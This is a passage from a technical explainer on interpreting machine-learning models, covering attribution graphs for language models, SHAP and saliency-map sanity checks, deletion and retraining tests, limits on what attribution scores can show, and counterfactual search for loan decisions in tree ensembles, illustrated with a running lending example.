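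4. **Prune the graph.** A short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. **Name the features.** People look at the texts that activate each feature, give it a label and group similar ones together.

In one example, the prompt named the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and started its acronym with an N, which the model had to complete. The graph had three main paths, which started at features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path went through features that promote the word's first letter and ended at the output "DAG".

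### What the substitute leaves out

After the second step, the adjusted substitute gives exactly the same output as the original network. The error terms force this match, so it is not evidence that the substitute works the same way. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, these terms are specific to the prompt, so the match holds only for that prompt. Without such adjustments, Ameisen and colleagues' largest substitute for a small 18-layer model matched its most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts, after they had excluded prompts where the answer was too obvious.

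*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) measured the gap in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and reported that its best substitute left 27% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained. In the substitute's graphs for 100 prompts, on average, about 90% of the influence arriving at a node came from identified features or tokens rather than error terms. But only 62% of the influence on the output came through paths from the prompt that avoided error terms entirely. The second figure is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If each step kept 90%, only 59% would remain after five steps.

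An older type of substitute scored 59% on the same measure of whole paths, so progress has been modest. Zhuo and colleagues also found that doubling the number of features removes about 11% of the unexplained variation. If that trend continued, halving that variation would take about 76 times as many features.

The graph also doesn't show why the network moves information from one token to another through attention, only what information it moves. In the acronym example, the word "National" appears to have hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the network directs its attention, which the graph can't show.

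### Checking links by intervening

Because the substitute may use different steps from the original, researchers test the links on the original network. To check the path from "Digital" to the letter D, they could suppress the "Digital" features during a run and see whether the features that promote D weaken and "DAG" becomes less likely. Ameisen and colleagues report that the effects of such experiments generally matched their graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. Users can build graphs for open models and run these experiments with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source package on PyPI.

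Even a correct graph may be hard to understand. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of online notes on the Anthropic work, reports satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. That may be enough for research into how models work, but a lender could not rely on it to explain every loan it refuses.

Recent work has tried to reduce the manual labour. *ADAG* (2026) describes a program that traces an output through the network's own neurons, groups those with similar roles and writes a description of each group. Using the original neurons avoids the errors of a substitute, but each neuron may be harder to interpret. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features. It tests this on one model and 15 reference graphs, and its grouping method ignores where in the network and the prompt each feature occurs.

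*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. Each graph explains one internal feature at one position and one step, so explaining a whole image would take a great many graphs.

### Testing SHAP on internal features

An alternative that takes less computation than a graph is to treat the internal features as inputs and give each one a SHAP score. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this in October 2026 with GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the model's internal features. They then scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a gradient method.

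Xie and Al-Moubayed measured each feature's real effect by changing its activity inside the language model and recording how this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The main comparison covered 116 features and tested 15 correlations between scores and measured effects. Six of them remained significant after a correction for running many tests, some of which will look significant by chance.

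Even this overstates the success, because SHAP and the two gradient-based methods are mathematically identical for one of the probes, so one result is counted three times. Without the duplicates, four of 11 survived. SHAP scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects (0.26 for one probe and 0.28 for the other) but not reliably with their direction, so a positive score didn't mean that strengthening the feature would make the model's next word more positive.

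On the probe where the three methods could differ, their rankings correlated more strongly with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the measured effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features that had changed, scoring 0.79 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, it scored 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none large enough to stand out.

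The SHAP scores explain the probes, but the experiments measured effects on the language model. A probe can rely on a feature that the model hardly uses when choosing its next word, so SHAP scores could be correct for the probe and still fail this test. The results are therefore mainly evidence against using a probe's scores to explain the language model, and they come from a single task and a single layer.

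## Testing an attribution against the model

For a large network, nobody has a list of correct scores to compare an attribution with, so analysts have to test its faithfulness indirectly. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution agrees with how the model computes its output. The checks below, starting with those that take the least work, can each expose certain faults, but none can prove an attribution right.

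### Checking the sum and repeating the run

The scores from Shapley values or Integrated Gradients should add up to the model's output for the case minus its output for the baseline. If they don't, the program may have used the wrong baseline, or too few points to approximate an integral. In the earlier saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), raising *x* from a baseline of −1 to 2 raises the output from −1 to 1, so the score for *x* should be 2. Suppose a program computes Integrated Gradients by dividing the line from −1 to 2 into four equal steps and taking the gradient at the middle of each. Three of the gradients are 1 and one is 0, so the program multiplies their average, 0.75, by the distance of 3 and returns 2.25. With 20 steps, it returns 1.95. The check doesn't apply to plain gradients, Grad-CAM or LIME, because their scores need not add up to this difference.

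Many wrong attributions pass this check. Our applicant's scores must add up to 0.38, but incorrect scores of +1.00 for late payments and −0.62 for debt would also add up to 0.38. KernelSHAP always passes, no matter how few altered copies it tries, because its formula forces the scores to add up to the required total.

Repeating the run with new random draws shows how much the scores depend on sampling. Suppose the lender computes our applicant's marginal scores from 10 randomly chosen background records instead of all 100. In every run, the scores add up exactly to 0.60 minus the average risk in that sample. But in more than a third of runs, debt scores higher than late payments, even though the exact scores are +0.18 for debt and +0.20 for late payments.

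The remedy for unstable scores is to enlarge the sample until they settle. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) did this before comparing methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, using 3,000 altered copies of each case for LIME on tabular data. For a model with only seven features, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 possible sets of features, which gives exact Shapley values. Stable scores can still be wrong, because a mistake in the program can produce the same error on every run.

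### Randomising the model's weights

If an attribution describes a model, it should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test for saliency maps, attributions that score each pixel of an image. They pointed out that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces sharp boundaries in a picture without using any model. A saliency map that outlines the right object may therefore reveal nothing about the model.

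"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two kinds of test. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the new saliency map with the original. It randomises the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input, and also one at a time. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. If the map stays the same in either test, it can't explain anything the original network learned about how images relate to labels.

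Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in its map after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

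The lending network shows why signs matter. Its output is 0.10 + 0.10*L* + 0.40*h*, and Integrated Gradients gives our applicant +0.30 for late payments and +0.20 for debt. If we replace the weights on *L* and *h* with random values of −0.30 and 0.20, the scores become −0.20 and +0.10. Late payments now lower the output, so the attribution depends on the weights. If we ignored the signs, late payments would still rank first and the attribution would seem to have changed little.

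### Criticism of the randomisation test

*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to an earlier version of this work, traced the apparent failure of Integrated Gradients to two choices, dropping the signs and counting pixels that match the black baseline, which score zero whatever the weights are. Nearly 80% of the pixels in the handwritten digits used for the test are black, and these shared zeros alone push the rank correlation towards 1. Without the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly would expect roughly that value even from random gradients, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which is the same in both maps.

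The result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that a picture of a digit contains only the digit, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. When they designed tasks in which the network had to use only one of several objects, guided backpropagation passed the check. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that conclusions from images don't carry over directly to text.

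In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Pure noise would rank very high, because two random maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps explain their good results.

They also show that randomising from the output backwards leaves much of the network's behaviour intact:

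- **Ignored regions:** if the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can. A faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.
- **Strong signals:** suppose half of the neurons in a layer are at least ten times as active as the other half. By the argument Binder and colleagues use, the weaker half has at most about a 6% chance of having the larger total effect on a neuron with random weights.
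- **Skip connections:** many networks copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. In one such network, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, so the explanations should have remained similar too.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

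$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here *e* is the original map, *ê* is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a map's scores, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over their range. This version needs only two maps per image and no measure of similarity between them.

The rankings changed considerably, and guided backpropagation moved above plain gradients. No method was best on every task, and in some settings established methods ranked below randomly generated scores. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the new versions scored only slightly higher, between 0.53 and 0.74. All ten methods changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so they all passed as a yes/no check of whether the map depends on the weights. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only for that check.

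Researchers still run the test in 2026, usually as a minimum requirement. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains the outputs of a weather model, compares the sum of the scores with the change in output, then randomises the model with five seeds. It describes such checks as necessary but not enough to establish scientific validity. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) also uses five random models, and it compares each map with the input, which can reveal a map that mostly copies the data.

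The choice of similarity measure remains a weak point. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its randomised version (1 would mean the same pattern). But the top tenth of image patches in the two maps overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative scores. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a method looked almost unchanged on two measures (about 0.99 and 1.00) but substantially changed on a third (0.45 to 0.56), although only the last three layers were random. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises every layer and drops that third measure because of the criticism from Binder and colleagues.

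For most users, a sensible version of the randomisation test randomises all layers with several seeds, keeps the signs of the attributions, leaves out features that match the baseline, and uses at least two measures of similarity.

### Deleting and inserting features

An attribution map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Deletion tests check the map's ranking of features by removing them in order of score, highest first, and recording the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, and faster than if the features were removed in random order. Insertion tests start from an empty input and add the features in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly.

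It helps to run both the deletion and insertion tests. Under the earlier rule that refuses anyone with either problem, deleting just one of our applicant's problems doesn't change the decision, but inserting either one into a clean application causes a refusal.

Deletion tests and randomisation tests can disagree about the same attribution method. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 photographs with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed gradients and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation does badly in the original randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* found two methods that did well on deletion tests but whose maps, by some measures, hardly changed under randomisation, and it treats their good results with caution.

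One reason to doubt deletion results is that all removal methods produce images unlike those the network was trained on, which alone may lower its output. Blurring keeps the colours and is less disruptive than grey squares, but it doesn't remove the problem.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted feature. These are the outputs for our applicant after deleting one feature:

| Replacement | Late payments deleted | Debt deleted | Larger fall |
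|---|---|---|---|
| Values of a person with neither problem | 0.10 | 0.20 | Late payments |
| Marginal average | 0.30 | 0.32 | Late payments |
| Conditional average | 0.43 | 0.40 | Debt |

The marginal Shapley values rank late payments first, and the conditional ones rank debt first. Each ranking passes the deletion test that fills in missing values the same way its Shapley values do, and fails the other test. A deletion test can show that a program has ranked the features badly for a given way of filling in missing values, but it can't show which way to use.

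### Retraining after deletion

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it. The analyst removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy, then repeats this with larger shares of the pixels removed. If the scores identified important pixels, accuracy should drop sharply. The drop is less likely to be due only to the images being unfamiliar, because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels.

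Comparing five methods at five levels of deletion, with three repeats of each, would take 75 training runs. The result is an average over many images, so it can't confirm the explanation of a single decision.

More seriously, ROAR tests a different model from the one that made the decision. Suppose again that the people with payday loans are exactly those with high debt, and that the lending model reads only debt. If the lender deletes the debt column and retrains, the new model can use payday loans instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would suggest that debt was unimportant, even though the original model relied on it. With images, the shape of the deleted area can also mislead, because the retrained model can recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole. ROAR is therefore better at showing where the data hold useful information than at showing which information a particular model used.

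### Planting a known reason

Another approach is to create a case where the right answer is known in advance. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) did this for tree models in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*. They generated 24 datasets with two features each. In half, the target depended on both features through an "exclusive or" rule, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In the other half, it depended only on the first feature. They varied the correlation between the features from 0 to 1 and inverted none, a quarter or half of the target labels. They trained small trees and random forests and compared six methods: LIME, a related local surrogate, three versions of SHAP, and Tree Interpreter, which uses Saabas's path method.

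No method matched the planted answer on average across all the datasets. LIME and the local surrogate gave too much credit to the irrelevant feature. Tree Interpreter was the most sensitive to noise. When both features mattered equally, every method except the local surrogate gave more credit to the first. The three versions of SHAP gave very similar results, which were the furthest from the planted answer.

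These results are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because Ayad and colleagues scored the methods against reasons they had built into the data, while the methods explain the trained models. When the target depended only on the first feature and the labels were clean, the single trees tested only that feature, however strongly the two features were correlated. But with a correlation of 0.9, the benchmark assigns 0.9 to the second feature and 1 to the first, so a method that correctly gives the second feature zero for these trees is marked wrong. The random forests, by contrast, divided their tests about equally between the features when the two were perfectly correlated. When half of the labels were inverted, there was nothing to learn and the models were right only about half the time, but the benchmark still used the original proportions as the correct answer.

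A test of faithfulness should therefore use a model whose calculation the analyst knows. For tabular data, the analyst can write the model by hand and include a column that the model never uses, like the payday-loan column in the earlier example. A method meant to show which entries the model responds to should give that column an attribution of zero.

Writing a neural network by hand is harder for images, so Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks that a network could solve only by using a known part of the picture. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to recognise the added shape, and each reached 99% accuracy. In the examples they show, gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

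In a harder task, the network was given two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained to name the object from one of two fixed groups. The maps for the trained network highlighted only the relevant photograph, whereas those for an untrained network highlighted both. The trained network was right about 77% of the time, so the planted reason probably didn't account for all its outputs. The evaluation also relies on inspecting example maps for two methods, and telling two separate objects apart is easier than finding a faint sign on a scan.

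An attribution method that finds one kind of planted reason may miss another. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment, SHAP performed differently on added clauses and deleted words.

### Comparing several methods

Many analysts run several methods and check whether they agree. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought that the sizes of scores could not be compared across methods.

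Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, the dataset about reoffending, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so one method's ranking partly reversed the other's. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, which has more features. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

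For images, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Agreement between methods evidently varies too much to be described by one number, such as the median that Sarpong and Commey cite.

In a second study, 25 people chose between conflicting explanations. They picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and the product of gradient and input in only 7.0%. They commonly said they chose a method because it had better theory behind it, its result matched their intuition, or people normally use it for tabular data. Matching intuition is a poor reason, because an explanation that exposes a fault in the model should look odd. Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 people who had met such disagreements in their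 own work (86%) described personal rules of thumb or no clear way to resolve them. The percentage is imprecise because so few people answered.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may disagree more on complex models because each gives a "differently false" explanation. Sarpong and Commey argue instead that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods rest on different assumptions. The lending network supports their view. Its gradients, Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values are all exact, but they differ because they measure different things.

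The pattern of agreement in the study supports the same conclusion. Gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input, and both take account of the size of the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed more.

Attribution methods can disagree because they answer different questions, but some disagreements are errors. If two programs are meant to compute Shapley values for the same output, with the same baseline and value function, any difference beyond sampling error means that at least one is wrong. An analyst should therefore match the output, baseline and value function before comparing scores. If the methods still measure different things, it is better to choose the one that answers the question at hand than to average the scores or take a vote.

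Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence, as Xie and Al-Moubayed's results suggested. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement. More generally, a model's owner can make its explanations misleading.

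## Predicting what the model would do if an input changed

A large positive score can be a poor forecast of how much the output would fall if the feature were lower, though people often read it as one. For our applicant, removing the late payments lowers the risk by 0.50 and lowering the debt lowers it by 0.40, but the marginal Shapley values are only +0.20 and +0.18. No other way of dividing the total could match both falls, because scores measured against the average applicant must add up to 0.38 and the falls add up to 0.90.

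Much of the gap arises because the two problems interact. Of the 0.60, 0.40 arises only when both are present. Removing either problem removes the whole 0.40, whereas an attribution has to divide it between them. The scores also compare the applicant with an average rather than with the result of a particular change. Suppose a simpler model used only late payments and returned a risk of 0.20 with them and 0.10 without. Removing them would lower the risk by 0.10, but their marginal score would be +0.06, because 40% of the comparison group also has late payments.

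### Why a score can't guarantee even the direction

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that many methods can't guarantee that their scores show even whether a change to an input would raise or lower the output. The theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is another name for efficiency, the axiom that fixes what the scores add up to.

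The idea is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose two models predict risk from the debt ratio alone, with straight lines between these points:

| Debt ratio | Risk in model 1 | Risk in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 (applicant) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The score is 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30 in both models because completeness makes it depend only on the two endpoints. But cutting the ratio from 0.45 to 0.40 lowers the risk by 0.06 in model 1 and raises it by 0.10 in model 2.

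Having scores for more features doesn't help predict how the model would respond to a change in the applicant's debt ratio. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values score each feature on its own function, so the other scores contain no information about the effect of changing the debt ratio. Using an average over many people as the baseline doesn't help either, because a flexible model can behave differently near the applicant's debt ratio and still keep the same average by compensating at debt ratios far from it.

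Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a hypothesis test. Someone sees only the scores φ(*f*) and must decide whether the model *f* belongs to a group *H*₀ (say, models in which the cut would not lower the risk) or a group *H*₁ (models in which it would). Let *h* be the probability that this person answers *H*₁. The theorems show that, for a rich enough class of models,

$$\inf_{f \in H_0}\bigl[1 - h(\varphi(f))\bigr] + \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\varphi(f)) \le 1.$$

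Each of the two terms is the lowest chance of a correct answer in one group. In the example, both models have the same score, so the person must answer *H*₁ with the same probability *q* for both. The answer is right with probability *q* for model 1 and 1 − *q* for model 2, and these add up to 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

"Rich enough" means, roughly, that the class contains pairs of models like these, which behave differently near the case but get the same scores. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

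### How much the theorems rule out

The result concerns the worst case. It shows that we can't tell from the scores alone whether they mislead for a particular model, not that they are useless for every model. For our applicant, the marginal scores put the two falls in the right order, but the conditional scores reversed them. The theorems also don't establish how often scores mislead in this way for trained models, although Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have seen many failures of explanation methods in practice.

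Linear models are an important exception. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its difference from the average, so anyone who knows that difference can recover the coefficient and predict the effect of any change. But a positive score doesn't always mean that raising the feature would raise the output. A low income can have a positive score for risk, even though raising it towards the average would lower the risk.

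The plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of very small changes, because most networks are nearly linear over a short enough distance. The theorems don't cover gradients, which are not complete. But the gradient is no use for a yes/no feature, which can't change by a small amount, or for a tree, whose output is flat between cut-offs.

A lender can also rule out model 2 by allowing only models in which the risk never falls as debt rises. But then the direction of the effect is known before anyone computes scores, and its size is still unknown.

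Attribution scores divide up the difference between a model's output and its output at a baseline. Defenders can fairly say that the calculation was never meant to forecast anything, but many people use the scores as forecasts. Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to that difference, because they consider it too restrictive. They keep only linearity from the usual axioms. They choose an attribution for functions that equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, then add up the results to explain a full model.

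### Linear scores and rankings

Dropping completeness may not be enough, because linearity causes trouble by itself. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, study how well scores rank features in tree models. Insertion and deletion tests reward a ranking whose top features produce a high output on their own and whose remaining features produce a low one. Li and colleagues combine the two aims into one objective:

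$$\max_{S \subseteq N}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\bigr),$$

where *v* is the value function and *N* the set of all features. They prove that for any linear attribution of more than three features, there are two sets that the scores can't reliably put in order. As in the earlier theorems, the two guaranteed success rates add up to at most 1. The reason is compression: a value function for ten features has 1,024 values, and a linear method reduces them to ten scores, so very different value functions can end up with the same scores.

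Their alternative optimises the objective directly:

1. Give each feature a probability of being known, starting at 0.5.
2. Compute how the objective changes as each probability rises.
3. Move the probabilities in the direction that improves the objective, and repeat, for example 100 times.
4. Use the average of the gradients from step 2 as the scores.

For a tree, computing one gradient takes time proportional to the number of leaves. With only two features, as in the lending example, the procedure always returns the ordinary Shapley values, so it can only improve on them when there are more features. On nine public datasets, with 200 cases for each tree, it clearly beat Shapley values and related methods on insertion and was competitive on deletion.

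That is a good result for ranking, but the method optimises something very close to what the tests measure. It also uses a path-dependent value function, so two equivalent trees can get different rankings. A high rank reflects what happens when a feature becomes unknown, not when it takes a particular new value.

Retraining a model can also change which features it relies on. If debt and payday loans nearly always occur together, one version may rely on debt and another, equally accurate, on payday loans. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful to each such model, stay the same across them and also order every pair of features. It proposes averaging the attributions over many models, which leaves strongly related features tied. The average varies less with retraining, but it doesn't describe the particular model that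 made the decision.

### Running the model on the change

The direct alternative is to decide which change matters, make it in the input and run the model again. For the two debt models, running each once more at a ratio of 0.40 shows a difference that does not appear in the scores. This method gives an exact answer for that change and needs no baseline or value function.

A run is exact only for the change it tests. A run at a ratio of 0.20 would return 0.10 in both models and would not show that model 2 penalises a small reduction. An analyst interested in a range of changes should therefore try values throughout the range. This is practical for one or two features at a time, but trying every combination is not, because ten features with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations.

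The altered case must also be consistent. If the model uses both monthly debt payments and the debt ratio, changing only one describes an applicant who can't exist. The analyst should change the raw records and recompute the input features from them. The result still shows only how the model's prediction would change, not whether paying off debt would make a real borrower more likely to repay.

### Searching for a change that alters the decision

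A refused applicant often doesn't have a particular change in mind and wants to know what would be enough. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering with counterfactuals, and a large literature on finding them followed. The usual method looks for the altered case *x*′ that minimises

$$\ell\bigl(f(x'),\, y\bigr) + \lambda\,\theta(x, x'),$$

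where *y* is the desired output, ℓ penalises missing it, θ is the cost of changing *x* into *x*′, and λ sets the balance between the two.

If the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 0.15, the smallest change that would get our applicant accepted is to remove the late payments, which lowers the risk to 0.10. Lowering the debt alone leaves the risk at 0.20, so the applicant would be refused even with low debt. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, call an "even if" statement like this a semifactual. It can be as useful as the counterfactual, because the applicant can use it to avoid a costly change that would achieve nothing.

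The cost function matters as much here as the baseline does for Shapley values. Somebody has to decide how a debt reduction of 1,000 compares with another year in the same job. Counting altered features favours one large change, while adding up squared distances favours several small ones. Many programs use a standard distance between the two lists of inputs, which may have little to do with the effort of making the changes.

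Finding the smallest change that would alter the decision is easy in a single tree. A program works out the smallest change needed to reach each leaf with the desired decision, then picks the smallest of these. In a tree ensemble, however, a case lands in one leaf of every tree, and the number of possible combinations of leaves grows rapidly with the number of trees. Artelt and colleagues review proofs that the search is NP-hard for tree ensembles and for ReLU networks, which means that no known algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only moderately with the model's size.

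They also prove that approximation is hard when the inputs are yes/no. If the famous conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee a value of the formula above within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. The proofs rely on models that encode a hard logic puzzle, though, and the problem may be much easier for a lender's trained model. Artelt and colleagues accept that approximate searches often return useful answers and suggest studying average cases next.

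### Exact search in tree ensembles

In practice, trees are much easier to search than these results suggest, because their outputs change only at cut-offs. If the trees test the debt ratio at 0.35 and 0.40 and nowhere in between, changing the ratio from 0.36 to 0.39 never changes the output. A program can therefore find an exact answer by checking only one value in each interval.

The model's cut-offs divide all possible inputs into boxes, each with a constant output. The best counterfactual is the point nearest the original input in any box with the desired decision. Ten features with 20 cut-offs each produce about 17 trillion boxes, so a program can't simply check them all.

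Parmentier and Vidal (2021) made the search efficient in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* by stating it as a problem for a general-purpose optimiser. The optimiser chooses a value for every feature and one leaf in every tree. The values must pass the tests on the paths to those leaves, and the leaves' combined output must give the desired decision. The optimiser finds the valid solution closest to the original input and proves that no closer one exists. This took seconds for ensembles of hundreds of trees on data with more than fifty features.

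Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compared Parmentier and Vidal's method with other kinds of optimiser on ten datasets. For random forests of 100 trees with up to five tests per path, where the trees average their predicted probabilities, the median time per case ranged from 6 to 62 seconds with Parmentier and Vidal's method and from 1.4 to 12 seconds with a new method based on constraint programming, which works directly with the intervals. When each tree instead casts a single vote, a third method, which translates the problem into logical clauses, was usually the fastest. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), gives the same advice on which method to use.

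A lender with thousands of refusals can do some of the work in advance. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) merge boxes where possible and store them in an index that quickly finds the nearest suitable one. They compared two exact methods with four approximate ones on a credit-risk dataset, again with 100 trees. The distance column compares the average size of each method's suggested changes with that of the smallest possible changes, excluding cases where the method found no answer.

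| Method | Preparation (seconds) | 1,000 answers (seconds) | No answer found | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual map (exact) | 0.9 | 18 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Parmentier and Vidal's optimiser (exact) | 5.9 | 1,273 | 0% | 1.0 |
| LIRE | 33 | 24 | 0% | 1.3 |
| EECE | 34 | 64 | 0% | 1.3 |
| DiCE | – | 1,885 | 16.6% | 1.3 |
| Feature Tweaking | – | 732 | 63.0% | 1.0 |

The approximate methods did worse on other datasets. DiCE's suggested changes were, on average, up to 4.8 times as large as necessary, and Feature Tweaking found no answer in up to 93% of cases. An applicant relying on these methods could pay off far more debt than the model requires, or be told that no change would help when one would.

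The map's main drawback is its preparation time. For 1,000 trees with up to ten tests per path, preparing the map took almost two hours on a breast-cancer dataset. A version that stops after a million boxes took three minutes and could still prove that every answer it returned was the best one.

### Several answers, and unrealistic ones

An exact search is guaranteed to find the smallest change that would alter the decision, but several changes may tie. If the lender's cut-off were 0.25 instead of 0.15, our applicant could get the loan either by removing the late payments or by lowering the debt. A program that returns only one of these may do so just because of the order of the columns. It is better to list several and let the applicant decide which is easiest.

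When two possible changes are almost equally small, very similar people can also get opposite advice. Suppose a lender approves loans of up to 5,000 and secured loans of 15,000 or more, but nothing in between. Someone who asks for 9,900 would be told to ask for less, while someone who asks for 10,100 would be told to ask for more, because those are the smallest changes that would lead to approval. Both answers are correct, so improving the search would not remove the difference.

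Without further conditions, the smallest change that would alter the decision may be impossible, such as becoming younger, or produce an unlikely applicant. Parmentier and Vidal therefore require a change to be actionable, meaning that the applicant could make it, and plausible, meaning that the resulting case resembles real ones. They measure plausibility with an isolation forest, a set of randomly built trees that separates unusual cases from the rest after only a few tests.

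In the comparison of optimisers, between 18% and 96% of the smallest changes were plausible without a plausibility condition, depending on the dataset. On a German credit dataset, about 70% were. With the condition, all the changes were plausible, but the constraint-programming method's median time on the German dataset rose from 3.4 to 12.2 seconds. The perfect plausibility score was guaranteed because the same isolation forest restricted the search and judged the answers, so someone who knows lending might still find some of the suggestions absurd.

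Even a plausible answer usually lies at the edge of a box, because the search favors the smallest change. A debt ratio that only just meets the cut-off may fail after the lender retrains the model or rounds the income differently. The remedy is to require a margin or to search for a change that works for several retrained models, although Artelt and colleagues report that this search is also NP-hard for neural networks.

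The smallest change to an image that reverses a neural network's decision is often the least informative. Tiny changes to many pixels can be enough, producing what is known as an adversarial example, and a search for the smallest change tends to find these. An altered medical scan could look identical to the original, so a doctor couldn't learn from it what the network had identified as a tumour. To get a useful answer, the analyst has to restrict the search to realistic scans, which usually requires a second network to generate them. The answer then depends on which scans the second network can generate, as well as on the network being explained.

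## From the model's inputs to causes in the world

Deleting the late payments from our applicant's file lowers the model's output from 0.60 to 0.10. That result is exact, but the experiment changed only the model's input, and the applicant's chance of repaying may depend on something else entirely. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the well-known example of ice cream and drowning. A model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales returns a higher number when someone raises the sales figure, but ice-cream sales don't cause drownings, and both increase in hot weather.

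Haufe and colleagues point out that people who look for ways to change a prediction typically assume that the same change would alter the real outcome. Checking that assumption requires knowing what causes what.

### Causal graphs

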